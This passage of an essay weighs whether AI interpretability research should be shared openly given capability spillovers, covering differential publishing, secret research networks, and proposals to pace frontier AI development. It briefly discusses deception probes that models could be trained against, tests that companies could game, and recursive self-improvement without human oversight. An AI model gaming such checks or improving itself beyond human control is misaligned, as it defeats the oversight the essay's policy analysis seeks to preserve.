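In 2023 Hobbhahn and Chan recommended "differential publishing", which means sharing a finding with fewer people the more it could help capabilities. The narrowest option they describe is sending a private document to a few trusted colleagues. The next is posting on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, public websites where an unusually large share of readers care about alignment. Wider still are releasing a preprint, the least that academics usually count as research, and submitting to a major conference, which reaches the largest and most mixed audience. Choosing a narrower option doesn't guarantee a small audience, because a forum post can go viral. Nanda's work on grokking (a network's sudden shift from memorising its training data to solving the task in general) circulated widely among academics after a Twitter thread about it took off.

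Hobbhahn and Chan thought that most of a project's direct benefit for alignment comes from a fairly small community working on similar topics. Limited sharing already reaches many of those people. Wider publication mainly adds citations, legitimacy and recruits, but also many readers who care more about capabilities. Hobbhahn and Chan advised caution by default, because researchers can publish a withheld result later but can't take back a published one.

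They considered foundational insights among the riskiest to publish, since these can change how people design or train models. Probes seemed less risky, and one more circuit of a familiar kind carried very little risk. But they also worried that companies would train their models against any published test for deception, so publishing a probe may be harmful even if it helps capabilities very little.

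### Open now, closed later

Soares proposed that interpretability researchers start working privately only as they got close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities. He thought the field's growth was important and that closing the field in 2023 would hinder it. Researchers would then share freely within a network of people from different organisations who had committed not to use what they learned to push the frontier.

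The schedule makes sense if spillovers grow with usefulness. In the earlier example, where usefulness doubles every year for five years, closing for the last two years would avoid 77% of the spillovers and keep the field open while it was growing. But it is hard to recognise when to close. Anthropic published its work on induction heads more than nine months before anyone published an architecture based on it, and few readers in March 2022 could have predicted that use. Researchers who publish by habit will probably publish the field's first dangerous insight too.

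Lucius Bushnaq, one of the researchers whose opinions Hobbhahn and Chan collected, pointed out that a network of this kind takes time to build and that organisations had hardly any way to talk to each other with some security and trust. He suggested starting with stronger norms around secrecy and with non-disclosure agreements, even ones based only on honour. He thought that failing to do this early could create an obstacle near the end, when time is most valuable. A commenter under Soares's post went into more detail, suggesting central lists of trusted people and organisations, standard protocols with security levels, and perhaps a forum off the public internet. The commenter wanted someone to start trial runs immediately and admitted that all of this would make research less efficient.

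Three years later, the largest teams still publish a lot, including the code for Anthropic's Jacobian lens.

### The case against secrecy

Nanda told Hobbhahn and Chan that publication was a "lower order bit" than the choice of what to work on. He thought that if publishing a result would do net harm, the researcher should probably have picked a different project. Stephen Casper made a similar point. Nanda was "pretty opposed to secrecy or paralysis", because getting good at interpretability seemed very important and the field was still bad at it. He considered "do no harm" an unrealistically high standard, and thought a better understanding of superposition was well worth the capability cost. But he wanted researchers to ask whether a result would directly help somebody improve capabilities without adding to anyone's understanding of models. Another contributor would publish almost everything,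 because they considered interpretability far down the list of things to worry about.

Secrecy also keeps results from people who would use them well. A company can't audit its models with a tool it doesn't know about, and any of several companies could build the first critical system. Amodei's (2026) description of Anthropic's strategy in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* relies on publication, because he expects other companies to adopt technical safety innovations once somebody publishes them.

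Secrecy also doesn't keep results from everyone who would use them badly. Much of the field works at companies that build frontier models, so a private result often stays with the engineers who could use it. Soares's network deals with this only if its members keep their promise inside their own companies. One of his commenters worried that if the people who take alignment seriously slow down, the fastest systems will come from teams that share freely and expect alignment to take care of itself.

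### The six-month trade

The commenter who compared two worlds five years on preferred the one with capabilities six months ahead and good interpretability tools in everyone's hands, which makes c six months in the race model. Interpretability gains from the trade if the tools are ready more than six months sooner. If the time lost to other safety work matters as much, they have to be ready more than 12 months sooner. With the high value placed on a month of takeoff in Gan's scenario, they have to be ready more than about seven and a half years sooner.

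He was comparing his preferred world with one that had no interpretability tools. A field starting from nothing in year five would be several years behind, so he is probably right unless a month of takeoff is worth about as much as Gan estimates.

Soares proposed something milder than having no tools, so a fairer comparison is between an open field and a closed network that keeps working. Suppose two years of interpretability work remain, and closing halves the number of people who can contribute but avoids all six months of spillovers. The formula used earlier for larger fields gives a delay of about 8 months if 67% of the work is serial, and about 19 months if 22% is.

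If only interpretability matters, keeping the research secret is a mistake whether the work is mostly serial or mostly parallel, because it delays the tools by more than six months. If other safety work matters equally, avoiding the spillovers is worth 12 months, so secrecy is right only when the work is mostly serial. Secrecy slows research least where extra people help least. It would therefore suit a small group looking for a better unit than the feature, but would be a poor fit for a software package that improves through use.

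### Spending a lead

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, distinguishes "capability restraint" from progress on safety in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. Amodei had proposed a form of this restraint for interpretability in April 2025. He wanted export controls on advanced chips to keep democracies ahead of China. As the democracies approached a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", they could use part of their lead to hold back until interpretability was on a firmer footing, and still get there first.

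The lead now looks smaller than the one or two years Amodei had in mind. In November 2026 he wrote that the top US companies usually stay within a few months of one another, and that their lead over the major Chinese ones seldom exceeds six to 12 months, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*. A company acting alone can therefore delay by only a few months before it loses its lead. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post from Tech Trenches, cites Amodei's statement that holding back the Mythos model from February to June probably used up a significant part of Anthropic's lead of several months.

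In September, Amodei argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels, if companies used it to advance alignment, could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. Today's models, he thought, finally gave researchers something useful to do with the time. Since a year or two is more than any one company or country could safely give up, his plan relied on cooperation. It had three steps:

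- Companies give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
- Democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately.

### The speed limit

In his November essay, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation. Three cover risk assessments, mandatory testing, and evaluators inside companies, and the other two are about speed. One is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of later ones. It is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human intervention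 or understanding. The other would let governments block training or deployment when a model passes a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety and security.

Anthropic itself has taken smaller steps. It will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, and has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually most expensive stage of training.

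In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated how much difference each measure would make. The table combines his median estimates with the simplest version of the race model, in which each extra month adds 0.8 points to interpretability's chance of being ready. It assumes that the slowdown doesn't delay the tools.

| Measure | Delay to dangerous AI | Gain in interpretability's chance (percentage points) |
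|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining | 2–3 days | less than 0.1 |
| 14-day wait, if kept up throughout the takeoff | about 2 weeks | 0.4 |
| 60–90-day wait from January 2027 | about 2 months | 1.7 |
| A slowdown of one year | 1 year | 10 |
| A slowdown of two years | 2 years | 20 |

The delays given for the two waiting periods are delays in reaching a Superhuman AI Researcher. Lifland expects the same waits to delay a Top-Expert-Dominating AI by more, about four weeks for the shorter wait and 3.5 to 5 months for the longer one. Delaying one pretraining run has little effect because the company's other research continues.

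By 2025, safety-motivated interpretability had sped up capabilities by a month at most, on a generous estimate. The 60–90-day wait would offset that at least twice over, and Anthropic's own 14 days would offset about half of it. A single very large discovery could bring future spillovers to roughly a year and a half, which only a slowdown measured in years would offset. Amodei's "year or two" would cover most of the plausible range, but nobody has yet adopted a measure that comes close to it.

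### How a slowdown changes the sign

A slowdown makes interpretability more likely to be ready in time, but it can turn a particular project's net effect from negative to positive or the reverse. In the earlier worked example, if critical systems are three years away, the conceptual part saves no time because the work that depends on it isn't finished, and its spillovers bring those systems a month closer. Suppose the dependent work consists of three steps, each lasting the average 15 months, for a total of 45 months. That is too long for a 36-month window, but an extra year would leave 47 months after spillovers, enough to finish all three steps. The conceptual part would then save 2.5 months and lose one, so its net effect would go from −1 month to +1.5.

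If critical systems are only one year away, the conceptual work does no harm, because spillovers have no time to spread. A two-year slowdown turns this into the three-year case, where the work does harm. The AI Futures Project's November forecast corresponded to chances of 60%, 30% and 10% for arrival in one, three and ten years. With those chances, a two-year slowdown raises the conceptual part from −0.15 months to about zero, and a three-year slowdown raises it to +1.5. A slowdown therefore makes long research programmes worthwhile only if it lasts long enough for them to finish.

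The kind of rule also matters. If regulators block a model until it meets a safety requirement, critical systems arrive when companies can build them or when they meet the requirement, whichever is later. A spillover moves only the first date, so c is zero while the requirement is what holds the systems back. A limit on computing power gives less protection, because a finding that gets more out of each chip still speeds up progress under the cap.

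Amodei prefers the safety thresholds, while Lifland prefers caps on the computing power that companies use for AI research. Lifland argues that the science of risk assessment is so weak that regulators would have to make contested judgements about individual models. The poor results of recent audits support his argument. A safety threshold works only if somebody can tell when a model has met it, and interpretability can't yet show this.

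Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published a similar proposal on the same day as Amodei's essay. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, they want limits on how far AI can exceed human intelligence, with safeguards in place before systems cross each threshold. *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, from the Chinese edition of the Ukrainian news site UA.News, adds that their first test would be whether people can see and understand what a model is doing. Under such a rule, the arrival date of critical systems would depend directly on monitoring tools. Better interpretability would help these systems pass and so arrive sooner, which is dangerous unless the test is a good one.

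### Using the time

The extra months help interpretability only if people spend them on it. UA.News reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and is moving more than 100 others. Anthropic has also found and fixed over 18,000 security issues, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Security work is a sensible use of the time because stolen model weights could undo a slowdown, but it doesn't bring the readiness date closer.

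Slowing AI development also slows the interpretability research that relies on AI. If half of interpretability's pace depends on the models available, a one-year slowdown delays the tools by six months, so the margin grows by six months instead of 12. Amodei's two-week waiting period partly avoids this because it exempts safety work. Interpretability researchers can use the newest model during that time while capabilities researchers can't, which is one of the most direct forms of differential progress anyone has proposed.

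But the exemption brings back the spillover problem, because a company has to decide which work counts as safety research, and interpretability is a borderline case. When Anthropic's researchers used descriptions of activations to learn why a model answered English questions in Russian, they were both auditing and debugging it. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety research.

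### Whether it will hold

Critics doubt that the slowdown is real or large enough. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had compared the September proposal to driving towards the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slowing from 90 km/h to 50. After reading about the 14 days, he changed the lower speed to 85 km/h.

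Zvi Mowshowitz, the blogger whose forecast appears above, argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence so that it can also lead a "race to the top" on safety, and that this draws its rivals into both races. Amodei promises to stop if he comes to believe that AI can't be built safely, but Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how Amodei would find out. He supports the proposed risk reports and tests, but doesn't see what would stop a company from gaming them. He also thinks the promise of employee-like access for evaluators hasn't entirely held up in practice, since companies have intellectual property to protect.

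Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, rejects Amodei's comparison of evaluators to supervisors inside banks. Banks accept supervisors because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Without similar government enforcement, he expects evaluators to be outmatched or to take jobs at the companies they evaluate.

Governments could enforce a slowdown, but many of them don't want to, or want something different. UA.News describes President Trump as sceptical of calls to slow down. It adds that an agreement among competitors to slow down could count as a cartel, and that OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal. Other politicians think pacing is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too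 powerful for humans to control. An OpenAI employee, writing in a personal capacity in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, supports laws that keep people in control of AI development, but fears that alarm about self-improvement will lead to policies that ignore economic growth, competition with other countries and national security.

China is the hardest problem for a long slowdown. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the US lead over China, so the two countries would probably have to slow down together. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the US is serious, and then negotiate. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, mainly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. If Lifland is right about how long this would take and Amodei is right about the politics, a slowdown couldn't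 last long enough to finish a serial research programme.

Dean Ball, who signed an open letter calling for pacing, said in a discussion quoted in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that most signatories he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown, to a rate still much faster than today's. AI is expected to speed up research, and such a slowdown would offset only part of that speedup. It may also delay progress by less time than it lasts, because money and ideas accumulate in the meantime and companies can use them when it ends.

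This uncertainty affects which projects interpretability researchers should choose now. Anthropic's interpretability team has turned to work that yields benefits within 18 months, which fits a future without a long slowdown. If a long slowdown does come, the team will have neglected conceptual work that the extra years would have made worthwhile. But researchers who start that work expecting two extra years and get only two weeks may have sped up capabilities without improving safety.
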